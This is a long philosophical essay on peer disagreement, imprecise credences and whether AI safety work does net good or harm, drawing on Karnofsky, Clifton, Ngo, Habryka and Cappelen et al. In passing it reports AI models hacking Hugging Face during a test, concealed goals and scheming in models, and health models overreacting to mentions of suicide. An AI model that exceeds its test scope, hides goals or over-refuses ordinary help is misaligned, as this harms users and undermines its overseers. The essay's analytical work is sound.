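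Suspended judgment is an attitude to a claim rather than a number, and philosophers disagree about how it relates to credence. On one view, suspending judgment is just having any precise credence between 0 and 1, so the researcher was already suspending judgment at 0.75, before hearing from the colleague. Jane Friedman objects that evidence can require a credence of 0 in a claim and still permit someone to suspend judgment about it. *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* (2022) defends the view on the grounds that her argument conflates two notions of rationality and two ways of lacking evidence. If suspension is a separate attitude, it can accompany either a credence of 0.5 or a range, and weak new evidence need not end it, since a credence of 0.545 is hardly enough for belief.

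### Keeping both credences

In *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, Elkin and Wheeler propose that peers who disagree should keep the set of their credences instead of averaging them. The researcher and the colleague would then both adopt the set containing 0.25 and 0.75.

Elkin and Wheeler explain this with prices. Two forecasters put the chance of rain in Riga at 0.4 and 0.55. The first would pay at most 40 cents for a ticket worth one euro if it rains, and the second would sell one for no less than 55 cents. Comparing prices gives the second reason to worry about paying more than 40 cents, and the first about selling for less than 55. Both should therefore buy only at 40 cents or less and sell only at 55 or more. By the same reasoning, the researcher and the colleague should pay at most 25 cents for a ticket worth one euro if the work helps, sell it for no less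 than 75, and refuse to trade at prices in between. Someone with a precise credence can't refuse like this, because if they expect to lose by buying at some price, they expect to gain by selling at it.

Keeping the set of probabilities also preserves what the peers agree about, while averaging can lose it. Suppose the forecasters also disagree about a biased coin, giving heads probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, but agree that the coin has nothing to do with the weather. If they average their probabilities for each combination of coin and weather, the chance of rain is 0.475 overall but 0.51 if the coin lands heads. They would then have reason to pay to see the coin before forecasting rain.

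This example counts against linear averaging, but not against every way of compromising on a single number. If the forecasters took the geometric mean of their probabilities for each combination and rescaled the results to add up to 1, the coin would still be irrelevant.

Weber (2021), in *Conciliatory Views on Peer Disagreement and the Order of Evidence Acquisition*, discusses two peers with credences of 1/4 and 3/4, like the researcher and the colleague. Weber recommends "spreading the difference", which means adopting the whole range between the two credences. The disagreement doesn't show that the midpoint is correct, and Weber thinks neither peer should settle on any one figure in the range. Elkin and Wheeler don't insist on including the figures in between, since those are the averages that made the coin seem relevant to the rain.

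If the result must stay within the peers' range, a peer's agreement can never make anyone more confident than the most confident peer already was. Elkin and Wheeler accept this, and say that the doctor in Christensen's example, who is at 0.97, should not become more confident on hearing that a colleague is at 0.96. That seems wrong if the two doctors have separate evidence. A range also ignores how many peers hold each view. If a hundred researchers are at 0.7 and one critic is at 0.05, the range is 0.05 to 0.7, the same as it would be with one researcher at 0.7. Elkin and Wheeler allow that one outlier among ten may have to give way to the other nine, but the range alone isn't enough to determine when.

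### Whether a range can narrow or guide a choice

A wide range may stay wide whatever people learn. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder describes someone who knows nothing about a coin and so starts with every possible opinion about its bias. They then see 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. Their credence in heads on the next toss still ranges from 0 to 1, because some of those opinions barely change after 1,000 tosses. Vallinder proves that even if the most extreme starting credences are excluded, the range will never become narrower than it was at the start.

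Limiting how strongly the opinions in the set can resist new evidence would let the range narrow. But Vallinder argues that such a limit goes beyond the evidence, which many defenders of imprecise credences wanted to avoid. Elkin also found, in *Imprecise probability in epistemology* (2017), that the approach has shortcomings when people learn from experience, although he still thinks it suits peer disagreement. Bradley is more optimistic, arguing that some imprecise models do better than precise ones on a set of standards that includes learning.

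The problem is smaller for the researcher and the colleague, whose set contains only their own two credences. If both consider a finding nine times as likely if the work helps as if it doesn't, their range moves from 0.25–0.75 to 0.75–0.96. The range widens if they interpret the finding in opposite ways, as supporters and critics of Anthropic did when the company delayed training. So their range will narrow only if they largely agree on what new evidence means.

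A range can also leave it unsettled whether to do the work. If the possible harm is as large as the possible good, the work is a good bet at 0.75 and a bad one at 0.25. Both ends of the range lead to the same choice only if the stakes are uneven enough, as when the possible good is more than three times the possible harm. Defenders of imprecise credences think it is a merit that a range sometimes doesn't settle the choice, because the evidence may not favor either option. But the researcher still has to choose. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor who can't tell whether surgery or medication is better has in effect decided not to operate if she keeps putting off the decision.

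### Karnofsky's near-even odds

In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, the host, Rob Wiblin, asked Holden Karnofsky whether people working on well-defined AI projects could be 60 percent confident of doing good. Karnofsky put the odds of having done good at worse than 51 to 49, by which he meant that the chance is only just above 50 percent. His estimate was about work meant to improve humanity's very long-run future, and it doesn't come from averaging anyone's opinions.

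Karnofsky's reasons concern unforeseen effects. A promising method for detecting scheming AIs might draw researchers away from another method that would have worked. A method that does work might make people think the problem is solved, or help a malicious group control its AIs and seize power. Karnofsky worries about the wrong humans taking over the world as well as about AIs doing so, and reducing one danger can increase the other. He also considers it possible that AIs would have run the future better than people will. Smaller risks include a safety researcher doing excellent work but annoying an important person at the wrong moment. Whenever he returns to a project, he has new thoughts about how it might help or harm.

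Wiblin suggested that 60/40 odds might be fair for some work judged over 20 to 50 years, though he thought most of it would probably make no difference. Karnofsky agreed that such odds become more reasonable as the aim gets narrower. But he said most people who go into AI are hoping for something much larger. Those who want a smaller but more reliable benefit, he said, should perhaps work on farm animal welfare or global poverty.

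The researcher is asking about one job over the next few years. Unforeseen effects are a weaker reason for even odds on that question than on whether AI safety improves the next billion years.

### Whether the doubts add up

Disagreement and unforeseen effects are different grounds for doubt. Two friends can disagree about a restaurant bill that has no hidden consequences. Unforeseen effects are a problem even for people who agree about everything and have read all the available evidence correctly, because they can all overlook the same side effect.

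In practice the two can overlap, because a colleague's credence may be low precisely because it allows for unforeseen effects. Suppose the researcher is at 0.9 and a colleague is at 0.6. Suppose also that unforeseen effects have a 75 percent chance of deciding whether the work does good or harm, and are equally likely to push it either way. What the researcher should do depends on whose figure already includes this:

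| What the figures include | Reasonable credence |
|---|---|
| Both already allow for unforeseen effects | 0.75, the average |
| Neither does | 0.56, the average moved three-quarters of the way to 0.5 |
| Only the colleague's does, and they agree about the foreseeable effects | 0.6, the colleague's figure |

In the last case, the researcher's 0.9 becomes 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6 once they make the same allowance. The two then agree, so there is nothing to average. If the researcher averaged first and then made the allowance, they would get 0.56 and count part of the same doubt twice. Colleagues can avoid this by giving their view of the foreseeable effects before saying how far they have moved toward 0.5 for the rest.

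Comparing notes can reduce doubt that comes from disagreement, but it may not reduce doubt about unforeseen effects, because a hundred colleagues who agree at 0.9 may all have missed the same effect. In the opening case, averaging 0.75 and 0.25 already gives 0.5, so unforeseen effects that are equally likely to be good or bad can't lower the figure further. They would still be a reason not to return to 0.75 if the colleague later came to agree with that figure.

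Perhaps nobody knows, however, whether unforeseen effects are as likely to be good as bad. Suppose there is a 50% chance that these effects decide whether safety efforts are net positive, and the probability that they are good could be anything from 0 to 1. If the foreseeable effects alone support a 0.75 probability that the efforts are net positive, the overall probability is a range from 0.375 to 0.875, not a single figure closer to 0.5.

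### Why Jesse Clifton stepped down

Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk in January 2025 because he was severely uncertain whether its work did more good than harm. In its annual review, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) describes its aim as reducing s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale, mainly by preventing conflict between powerful AI systems. Clifton had thought for six years that this was the most important work in the world.

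In the Center on Long-Term Risk's announcement, Clifton wrote that he had become increasingly convinced by arguments that "we are clueless about the sign" of efforts to reduce s-risks, judged by their expected effect on total suffering. He thought the same might be true of efforts to improve total welfare in general. The center's other conceptual researchers had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. Given this, he didn't think it made sense for him to lead the organization.

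Clifton couldn't tell whether even the expected effect of the work was good or bad. Karnofsky is less doubtful, since his near-even odds are about the actual effect and he still thinks the work is worth doing. Clifton didn't claim that the work does harm, and he didn't cite his colleagues' disagreement as the source of his doubt.

He continued to act, moving part-time to Polaris Ventures, a grantmaker, to lead its animal welfare funding and help with its AI grants, while staying part-time at the center. He thought animal welfare was more likely to be worthwhile by his own standards, "though I'm not confident that cluelessness doesn't undermine this, too".

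Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, who succeeded him, wrote that they took his arguments seriously. They agreed that long-term consequences are hard to predict and that they were probably unaware of many important considerations, but they remained convinced that the work should continue. People who had worked together for years and knew the same arguments disagreed about whether anyone could judge if the work was net positive or net negative.

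### The case for a single best guess

Philosophers who favor precise credences can reply that people like Clifton have to compare their options anyway, and that a best guess, however rough, keeps those comparisons consistent. Elga illustrates this with two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the other wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. If your credence in heads ranges from 0 to 1, each bet's expected value ranges from a loss of $10 to a gain of $15, so it seems reasonable to decline each one. But by declining both, you give up a certain gain of $5. With any single credence in heads, at least one bet has a positive expected value. Elga concludes that credences should be precise.

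Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that Elga hasn't ruled out every way of making decisions with a range of probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga has since acknowledged that one kind of rule does forbid declining both bets. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele point out that this kind of rule leads to strange choices in other cases, and they defend rules that permit declining both. The matter is still open. *Ambiguity, Coherence, and Performance* says that fitting this sort of uncertainty into a theory of rational choice is extremely hard. It finds problems with one recent rule but more promise in some others.

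Critics also ask why someone who thinks 0.5 is too exact should accept a range that ends at exactly 0.25 and 0.75. The researcher's endpoints are at least not arbitrary, since they are what two people believe. The philosopher Aidan Lyon has proposed adding a best guess to the range, so the researcher could report 0.5 together with 0.25 to 0.75. Readers who saw both would know not to treat the 0.5 like the chance of heads on a fair coin.

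## When critics judge the whole field harmful

Whole-field critics think AI safety as a whole has made the world worse, whereas someone who thinks one lab or agenda does harm may still think well of the field. Schmied doesn't share the whole-field view but reports that some people do, and associates worries about the field's culture with long-standing members Oliver Habryka and Richard Ngo. Both have criticized the field severely, but in the texts below neither calls all of it net negative.

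Habryka runs Lightcone, the organization behind LessWrong. In messages collected in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, he wrote in October 2022 that he worried much field-building work, including a lot of his own, was net negative. In January 2023, Lightcone announced that it would close a Berkeley office that cost about $110,000 a month and that some 500 to 600 people had used. Habryka thought growing the field was likely enough to do harm that he could no longer justify the effort and money. But he called himself uncertain, and suspected that some of his unease came from disliking how professional his surroundings had become. A colleague who discussed the closure with 16 people became more hopeful about such projects after learning of some unexpected benefits.

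Ngo has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), he writes that "alignment research", as people now use the term, is no longer "robustly good for the world", and that the field contains too much harmful and deceptive work for him to promote it broadly. He also says he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad, and that most progress on alignment still comes from people close to the field. His main charge is "pessimization", his word for producing the opposite of one's stated goals. He distrusts the field's leaders, which is different from judging their total effect to be negative.

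### Founding the leading companies

Some critics argue that people worried about AI started the race they feared. This argument shows that the field is net negative only if three things are true: these people did much to create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic; powerful AI would have come later without them; and the delay would have been worth more than everything else the field has done.

Ngo gives a good deal of evidence that safety-minded people were involved in AI development. Shane Legg gave talks about the dangers of AGI before he co-founded DeepMind. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei pushed to build GPT-2 and GPT-3, arguing in part that safety research needed stronger language models. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and in 2020 helped start its first large language model. Ngo relies partly on memory and has withdrawn one criticism of Amodei, but the general pattern doesn't depend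 on that criticism.

It is harder to show that AI would have come later without them. In *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, a LessWrong thread about Anthropic's early backers, one investor (apparently Tallinn, who also funds safety work) replies that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so ordinary venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic instead. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky similarly argues that many people in the industry want to go fast, so he denies that the race is a trap in which everyone would like to slow down.

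That described 2025 better than the previous decade. Ngo recalls that in 2019 almost nobody at DeepMind except Legg was sympathetic to the idea that AGI might be about six years away. He also notes that when researchers said someone else would build a chatbot if they didn't, the person most likely to do so was often another safety-minded researcher.

This matters because criticizing the whole field means considering what would have happened without any of these people. Suppose three safety-minded teams would each have built a successful chatbot, one at the start of 2022, one in mid-2022 and one at the start of 2023, and nobody else would have done so until 2025. Removing any one team delays the first chatbot by six months at most, but removing all three delays it by three years. The investor grants that the criticism is fair under a theory of choice in which people should decide as if for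 everyone who reasons the way they do. In a passage quoted in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, Ngo uses the phrase "jumping down the slippery slope" for treating an outcome as so inevitable that one's own contribution hardly matters.

The best reply concerns the third premise. Anyone who blames the field for the companies must also credit it with everything else that grew out of the same concern, including most of the people who now study catastrophic risks from AI. Without the field, the same technology might have arrived a few years later in a world far less prepared for it. A critic would have to argue that the delay would have been worth more than the preparation, and Ngo doesn't claim to know that.

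Commenters on Ngo's earlier post, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, offered another defense. One argued that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, and that drawing attention to AGI was bound to make some people race toward it. Perhaps no available strategy would have done better. This may excuse the people involved, but it doesn't change whether their work did more harm than good, since a field can do harm even if no one in it made a foolish choice.

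Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that by September 2026, AI executives were urging governments and rivals to impose restraint across the industry. Supporters of the field can count this as a benefit of having worried people in charge, though critics can answer that the executives are asking for help with a race they helped to start.

### Useful products and false comfort

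Habryka's 2022 list includes the two usual complaints about RLHF, that it makes unsafe systems look safe and that it turns them into products that bring money into AI. Critics of the whole field can extend these complaints to its other work.

 

The critics' general argument is that the field is good at fixing faults customers can see, such as rudeness and rambling, but poor at fixing hidden ones, such as a concealed goal. If so, its work mostly helps companies sell models that remain dangerous.

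Ngo discusses two replies from Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. He also thinks holding back would have led to faster and more abrupt progress later, once people realized what the models could do. Ngo finds both replies weak. OpenAI had reported that its raters preferred a small model trained with RLHF to a model more than 100 times larger trained without it, which suggests the method had great commercial value. Beth Barnes cautioned that the small model had probably learned those raters' particular tastes.

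Another reply is that companies want well-behaved products and would have developed methods for making them without a safety field. If so, the field deserves less blame for the commercial effects of those methods, but supporters must reduce the credit they give it for the safety benefits by the same amount.

The charge of false comfort holds only if people would be more careful without reassurance. Habryka's own list gives some reason to doubt this, since he thinks learning about the dangers of AGI has mostly made people race faster. If frightened developers race anyway, reassuring them does little harm, but reassuring governments and the public could still do a lot of harm because they might otherwise have insisted on a halt.

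### Lost benefits and concentrated power

Other critics think the field holds AI back too much. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) describes accelerationists, who want to expand AI's abilities as quickly as possible and regard safety concerns as overhyped. In *Matthew Barnett's shortform*, Barnett disagrees with most effective altruists about whether to slow AI down, and thinks the case for slowing it rests on many questionable assumptions. Barnett still supports most of effective altruism's principles, and doesn't call AI safety as a whole harmful in the shortform.

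Accelerationists argue that advanced AI would do great good, that safety politics delays it, and that the delay does more harm than the added safety prevents. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a third of those deaths, a year's delay would mean roughly 20 million more deaths, or about a quarter of 1 percent of the people alive. Even counting only people alive today, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Accelerationists therefore need to show that the risk is tiny or that delay does almost nothing to reduce it. The second is plausible for some measures. A commenter under *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* complained that a health application was stuck on old models because newer ones overreact when a patient mentions suicide. A restriction like that can leave patients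 worse off without making extinction any less likely.

Ngo is more concerned about power. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, he observes that people often judge a policy by how it shifts the balance of power, even when the arguments for the policy are good, and that this is sensible when arguments are often excuses for seeking power. He also complains in his 2026 post that companies' work on making models "harmless" came to include enforcing political views. A critic of the whole field would add that rules on who may build advanced AI leave the technology in the hands of a few companies and governments, and that this is worse than the dangers the rules prevent.

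Defenders reply that an unregulated race can also concentrate power, if one company or country wins it. Schmied lists dangers both in centralizing power, which makes authoritarian rule more likely, and in spreading it, which makes misuse more likely. The field's effect therefore depends on which policies its members promote, and they promote different ones.

Some people go further and call talk of extinction a corporate publicity stunt. David Krueger, an AI professor, told a Canadian parliamentary hearing that this is "demonstrably false" because the concerns are decades older than OpenAI and Anthropic (openparliament.ca). That answers the charge about motives, but sincere people can still end up giving companies more power than they should have.

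### Harm to the AI systems

If AI systems have interests that matter morally, efforts to control them might wrong them. Schmied lists this as a risk. One commenter under *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* asserts that many control methods "are hurting the models" without making future minds any happier. The commenter expects that suppressing parts of a mind built from human writing will damage the rest of it, much as stopping a simulated organism from growing one limb might deform its whole body. But the commenter doesn't judge the whole field harmful, and wants more work on getting very powerful minds to care about all living things.

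A critic who condemns the whole field on these grounds must show that present or future systems can be harmed, that safety methods harm them, and that the harm exceeds the good done to everyone else. Nobody has settled whether AI systems can be harmed. Even a small chance could matter, given how many copies companies run, but we would still need to know which methods are harmful. Training might make a system suffer under its restrictions or make it content with them. Even without a safety field, companies would train models to obey, because customers want that. Much of the field's work, such as studying regulation or securing model weights, doesn't alter the models.

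### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) give an argument that safety measures are dangerous precisely because AI threatens humanity. They present it as a puzzle in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to an implausible conclusion, though they find it surprisingly hard to answer.

Imagine watching a rock climber who you are certain will fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling eventually. A fall now would break a few bones, while a fall from higher up could kill her, so you shouldn't give her the chalk. The version about AI has four premises:

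1. Certain Failure: AI will at some point suffer a safety failure.
2. Getting Worse: the greater AI's expected power at its first failure, the worse the expected state of the world.
3. Comparison: safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. Common Decency: you shouldn't do something if you expect it to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present an argument with four premises, which concludes that we shouldn't provide AI safety. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilizing surgical instruments, which doesn't make the instruments more dangerous over time. They think rejecting one premise, Common Decency, would be a desperate response, so the dispute is about the other three.

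Optimists reject Certain Failure because they expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable the measures can be. Near-perfect safety also gets harder to achieve, like hitting an ever smaller part of a bullseye, while doing damage takes no such precision. And if AI helps with safety as much as it adds to the danger, the balance between the two will fluctuate, so a brief lapse late on could be catastrophic.

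These are reasons to expect difficulty, but they don't make failure certain. If the risk of failure stays at 10 percent a year, the chance of getting through 50 years without one is about half a percent. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves every year, the chance of never having a failure is 81 percent. Cappelen and colleagues say merely making disasters rarer makes the next one worse, but this assumes there will be a next one. Suppose a failure is certain without safety measures and does 10 units of harm, while a failure with them would do 100. The measures are worthwhile if they cut the chance of ever failing to below 10 percent.

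*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement isn't enough to match the higher stakes. The graphs are based on the author's intuitions rather than data. If they are roughly right, optimists can point to the improvement but can't yet say it is fast enough.

People who favor mitigation, which means limiting the damage when a failure comes, like padding the ground under the climber, could challenge Getting Worse. Cappelen and colleagues answer that mitigation faces the same obstacles as prevention, and that nothing can bring back the dead. Mitigation might also make the timing of failures less predictable, which raises the expected damage if damage grows steeply with an AI's power. For instance, if damage is the square of power, a certain failure at power 5 does 25 units of damage, while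 an even chance of failure at 2 or 8 does 34 on average. Cappelen and colleagues concede that some measures both prevent and mitigate, and that these might be a great idea. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher, but she could also grab them to slow her fall.

The premise also weakens if there is a limit to how bad things can get, just as extra height makes no difference once a fall would kill the climber. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI could do worse than kill everyone, for example by torturing people forever. Someone who thinks extinction is by far the most likely disaster could answer that, once AI is powerful enough to cause it, delaying the first failure mostly gives people more years of life.

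Holists say the argument puts too much weight on the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you save it, the first successful attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but the total falls from 432,000 to 430,000. Cappelen and colleagues agree that you should save the village. They doubt that AI is like this, because a small early disaster might prevent a larger one, and because systems that seem safe might attract money that makes the final disaster come sooner.

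Other holists think that the benefits of AI outweigh even a final catastrophe, which Cappelen and colleagues consider a dangerous gamble. Still others think that people learn more from a serious first failure than from a mild one. The main reply to them is that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse. This doesn't quite address the holist's claim that what people learn from one climb changes the next. Cappelen and colleagues admit that they have no decisive argument against someone who thinks that a bad enough fall would end climbing forever.

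The Comparison premise seems the weakest as a claim about the whole field. Some safety work is like a climber's chalk and helps developers build more powerful AI, but other safety work restrains them. A binding limit on training, if it held, would make AI less powerful at its first failure. Tests can do the same by revealing problems early. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, describes how OpenAI's models had access for months to what amounted to a shared message board during training. The company noticed only after its models hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in a test of their hacking skills. Many people became far more alarmed as they learned the details, even though the incident was nowhere near a failure in the paper's sense. The test counts against the Comparison premise if this alarm leads to lasting restraint, but supports it if OpenAI just fixes the flaw and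 builds a stronger model.

Even if the argument is sound, it counts only against safety work that lets companies build more powerful systems, not against the whole field. It supports work that stops companies from building them. Cappelen and colleagues mention as possible consequences bans on some AI research, limits on hardware and a move away from certain kinds of safety work.

### Whom to count

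Surveying the field's members won't show how many informed people agree with the critics, because most members joined thinking the work would help, and people who decide that it does harm tend to leave. Jesse Clifton gave up leading the Center on Long-Term Risk because he couldn't tell whether its work did good. Habryka wrote in 2022 that many people he had once considered promising contributors now wanted to stay away from the field's social circle.

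Suppose 1,000 people study the field closely and 700 conclude that it does harm. If 80 percent of the 300 supporters join the field but only 10 percent of the critics do, it will have 240 supporters and 70 critics. A survey of members would find 77 percent in favor, although only 30 percent of those who studied the question were. Nobody knows the real rates at which people join and leave, so a survey of members can't establish what everyone who has studied the field thinks.

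Outsiders are less likely than members to have learned their views from the same few essays, but many are judging a field they know only by reputation. Until recently, most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", as Krueger told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, and many had little reason to study it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds hardly any scholarly work that systematically opposes the concern about extinction, so it reconstructs the opposing arguments from popular media. These include the Distraction Argument, that talk of extinction draws attention away from other problems.

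Some well-informed people are also easy to overlook. A commenter under Ngo's 2026 post described a research group that, in early 2023, had thought of several ways to make language models more capable and kept them secret. The group got almost no credit for this and had trouble raising funds. The commenter added that people who join a leading company and then resign in protest become well known, while those who saw the problem and never joined do not. So the best-known critics may not be representative of critics as a whole.

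Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, told Transformer that academics had regarded the field with the suspicion one feels toward "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". The philosophy of religion has a similar problem. Most specialists in it believe in God, while most other philosophers don't. The specialists may have been persuaded by arguments that others haven't studied, or believers may be more likely to choose the subject, and a headcount can't show which. Homeopaths also believe in their field, but clinical trials can test their remedies, so an outsider can reject their consensus without mastering their theories. AI safety is closer to the philosophy of religion, because no trial can compare the world with one that never had the field.

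Under Independence, being outside the field is a poor reason for members to discount critics, because whether people join depends partly on the verdict in dispute. Members can legitimately discount critics who don't know what the tests found. Likewise, critics can't dismiss members merely for having stayed. Since no headcount is reliable, members can learn more from critics' reasons than from how many critics there are.

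### Critics who reject each other's reasons

Critics who agree that the field is harmful may disagree about nearly all the reasons. Someone who blames the field for founding the AI companies thinks it did harm by speeding AI up, while an accelerationist thinks it did harm by slowing AI down. Each would have to count the effect the other describes as a point in the field's favor.

Suppose the field is harmful if either of two claims is true. A is that it disastrously accelerated the AI race, and B is that its methods seriously wrong AI systems. One critic gives A a credence of 0.8 and B 0.05, and another gives A 0.05 and B 0.8. If A and B are independent, each critic's credence that the field is harmful is 1 − (0.2 × 0.95) = 0.81, so averaging their verdicts also gives 0.81. But averaging their credences in A and B first gives 0.425 for each claim, and the verdict is then 1 − 0.575² ≈ 0.67.

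The gap is larger under some of the other pooling rules:

| Rule | Combining the verdicts | Combining the reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Linear average | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Upco | 0.95 | 0.32 |

Under Upco, the two critics' verdicts count as separate evidence of harm, which raises the combined credence in harm to near certainty. When Upco is applied to their reasons instead, each critic counts as strong evidence against the other's main claim.

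There is a case for combining the verdicts. Suppose you think one critic is a good judge of the whole matter and the other is hopeless, but you can't tell which is which. Your credence should be 0.81, because that is the answer whichever critic you should trust. This amounts to thinking that A and B are linked, because if one critic's claim is true, the other's is probably false.

Usually, though, people are good judges of only some things, and then it makes more sense to combine the reasons. A historian of the AI companies may know a lot about A, and a philosopher of mind may know more about B. We can then rely on each for their own subject. If the historian is the critic who gives A 0.8 and the philosopher is the one who gives B 0.8, the probability of harm is 0.96. If the roles are reversed, so the historian gives A only 0.05 and the philosopher gives B only 0.05, it is about 0.10. Both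 verdicts are 0.81 in either case, so we can't tell the cases apart from the verdicts alone.

The dispute over speed shows how misleading agreement on a verdict can be. Suppose the field does harm if it sped AI up and faster AI is bad, or if it slowed AI down and faster AI is good. One critic is 90 percent sure that it sped AI up and 90 percent sure that faster AI is bad. An accelerationist gives each claim only 10 percent. If the two questions are independent, each critic's credence in harm is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. But averaging their answers to each question gives 0.5 for both, and so a credence in harm of only 0.5. A member of the field who counted these critics as two informed votes against it would be giving weight to an agreement that disappears once they explain their reasons.

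Supporters may also approve of the field for conflicting reasons. One may think it helps because safety-minded companies lead the AI race, and another because campaigners are slowly bringing that race to a stop. Each may think the other's favorite part of the field is its worst, so a member of the field who finds their agreement reassuring should ask both why they approve.

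## What to work on and what to do while the disagreement lasts

Someone can have a range of probabilities, or no opinion at all, about whether their work does good, and still have to decide whether to do it tomorrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor whose colleagues disagree about whether to operate, though all of them think it is a close call. She should probably suspend judgment about which treatment is better, but she still has to choose, because putting off the choice is in effect a decision against surgery.

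The researcher whose credence has fallen to 0.5 is in the same position. Quitting would end any harm the researcher does through the job, but if the researcher's tests were catching dangerous flaws, the company may then miss them. Many people think it is worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it, and anyone who agrees has a reason to lean toward quitting. That reason comes from their moral views, not from the disagreement with the colleague.

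### Why even odds don't settle the choice

At a credence of 0.5, the work is a good bet if the possible good is larger than the possible harm. If the researcher's tests will do either 10 units of good or 6 units of harm, their expected effect is 2 units of good. The researcher and the colleague could both settle on 0.5 and still disagree about quitting, because they have different harms in mind.

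The choice also depends on what other jobs are available. The researcher's present job does 2 units of good in expectation, so they should move if they could do 3 units at a university, but stay if the only alternative is a job that makes almost no difference.

A person can also learn whether a job helps by doing it. Suppose a job is equally likely to do 4 units of good a year or 4 units of harm. Five years of it would have an expected effect of zero. But if the first year will reveal whether the job helps, the person can leave after that year if it does harm and stay for four more if it does good. The expected effect of the first year is still zero, but the other four have an even chance of adding 16 units of good, which raises the expected total to 8.

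Carlsmith had a reason of this kind for joining Anthropic. He wasn't confident it was the best place for him to work, but he thought this was plausible enough to be worth "getting more direct data on". The argument is much weaker if a harmful job can do great damage early. If the job did 20 units of harm in the first year, that year would average −8, which would cancel the whole benefit of learning. The argument also fails if working at the company makes people worse at noticing harm.

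### Persisting with an approach that may be wrong

A research field can try many approaches at once, whereas a doctor has to choose one treatment for a patient. Researchers therefore have a reason to persist with an approach that their peers consider mistaken.

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, two prominent scientists, Neil Ferguson and Johan Giesecke, disagreed publicly about how deadly the virus was and whether strict measures would save many lives in the long run. Ferguson led a research team at Imperial College London, and Giesecke advised Sweden's public health agency. They had much the same data, and neither gave way. Conciliationists would say that both should have become less confident, but philosophers of science often defend such stubbornness because it keeps rival ideas alive. Cocchiaro and Trpin argue in *The Puzzle of Scientific Disagreement* that neither view can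 be explained away. A scientist who ignores a peer's disagreement may be unreasonable as an individual and still benefit the scientific community.

For example, suppose ten researchers want a method for detecting hidden goals in AI models. They agree that only one of two approaches can work, and they give approach A a 60 percent chance of being the right one and approach B a 40 percent chance. Each researcher on the right approach has an independent 30 percent chance of finding the method. If all ten choose A, the chance that someone succeeds is 0.6 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰), or 58 percent. If five work on each, it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. The field is therefore much better off with five researchers on B, even though those five think B probably can't work.

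Cocchiaro and Trpin think persistence makes most sense when new evidence is likely to arrive. Two friends who disagree about whether a distant car was a Jeep or a Land Rover will probably never see it again, so they should both become less sure. Two teams with different theories about a rare disease can keep experimenting, and if they compromised now, they might abandon the right theory. Most disputes over research agendas in AI safety resemble the second case, since new models to test appear every few months.

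### Endorsing a theory without believing it

A researcher can more easily keep working on a disputed theory in good conscience if the work doesn't require believing it. Fleisher, in *Rational Endorsement*, describes an entomologist, Ellie, who studies a brightly colored moth. Most of her colleagues think the colors warn predators that the moth is toxic. Ellie also finds this more likely, but she takes up a rival theory, that the moths use their colors to signal to each other, because hardly anyone is investigating it. She gathers evidence for it, defends it against objections and sometimes asserts that it is true, though outside work she admits that she doesn't believe it.

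Fleisher calls this attitude endorsement. Someone who endorses a theory plans research around it, reasons from it, feels obliged to defend it and sticks with it when objections appear. They must be trying to help the inquiry succeed, and they must not know the theory to be false, but they may think it improbable. Belief has a stricter standard, since it is irrational to believe something you think is probably false.

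Ellie chose the signaling theory because few others are working on it. That isn't evidence that the theory is true, but it is still a legitimate scientific reason, because it concerns how to divide the work. Fleisher contrasts it with endorsing a theory because the lab that studies it is near a good sandwich shop. Even if the sandwiches improved one's research, they would be the wrong kind of reason. A safety researcher who picks an agenda because a company pays well for it is choosing for much the same kind of reason.

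Fleisher's *Intellectual Courage and Inquisitive Reasons* gives the example of Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who pursued the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers when the scientific consensus and most of the evidence were against it. They turned out to be right, but their choice would have been reasonable even if they had been wrong, because the theory was worth testing.

Endorsement may also help conciliationists answer the objection that their view defeats itself. In *How to Endorse Conciliationism*, Fleisher imagines Connie, a philosopher who defends conciliationism until she meets peers who reject it. As the theory requires, she lowers her credence in it below 0.5. She no longer believes the theory, but she can go on endorsing and developing it.

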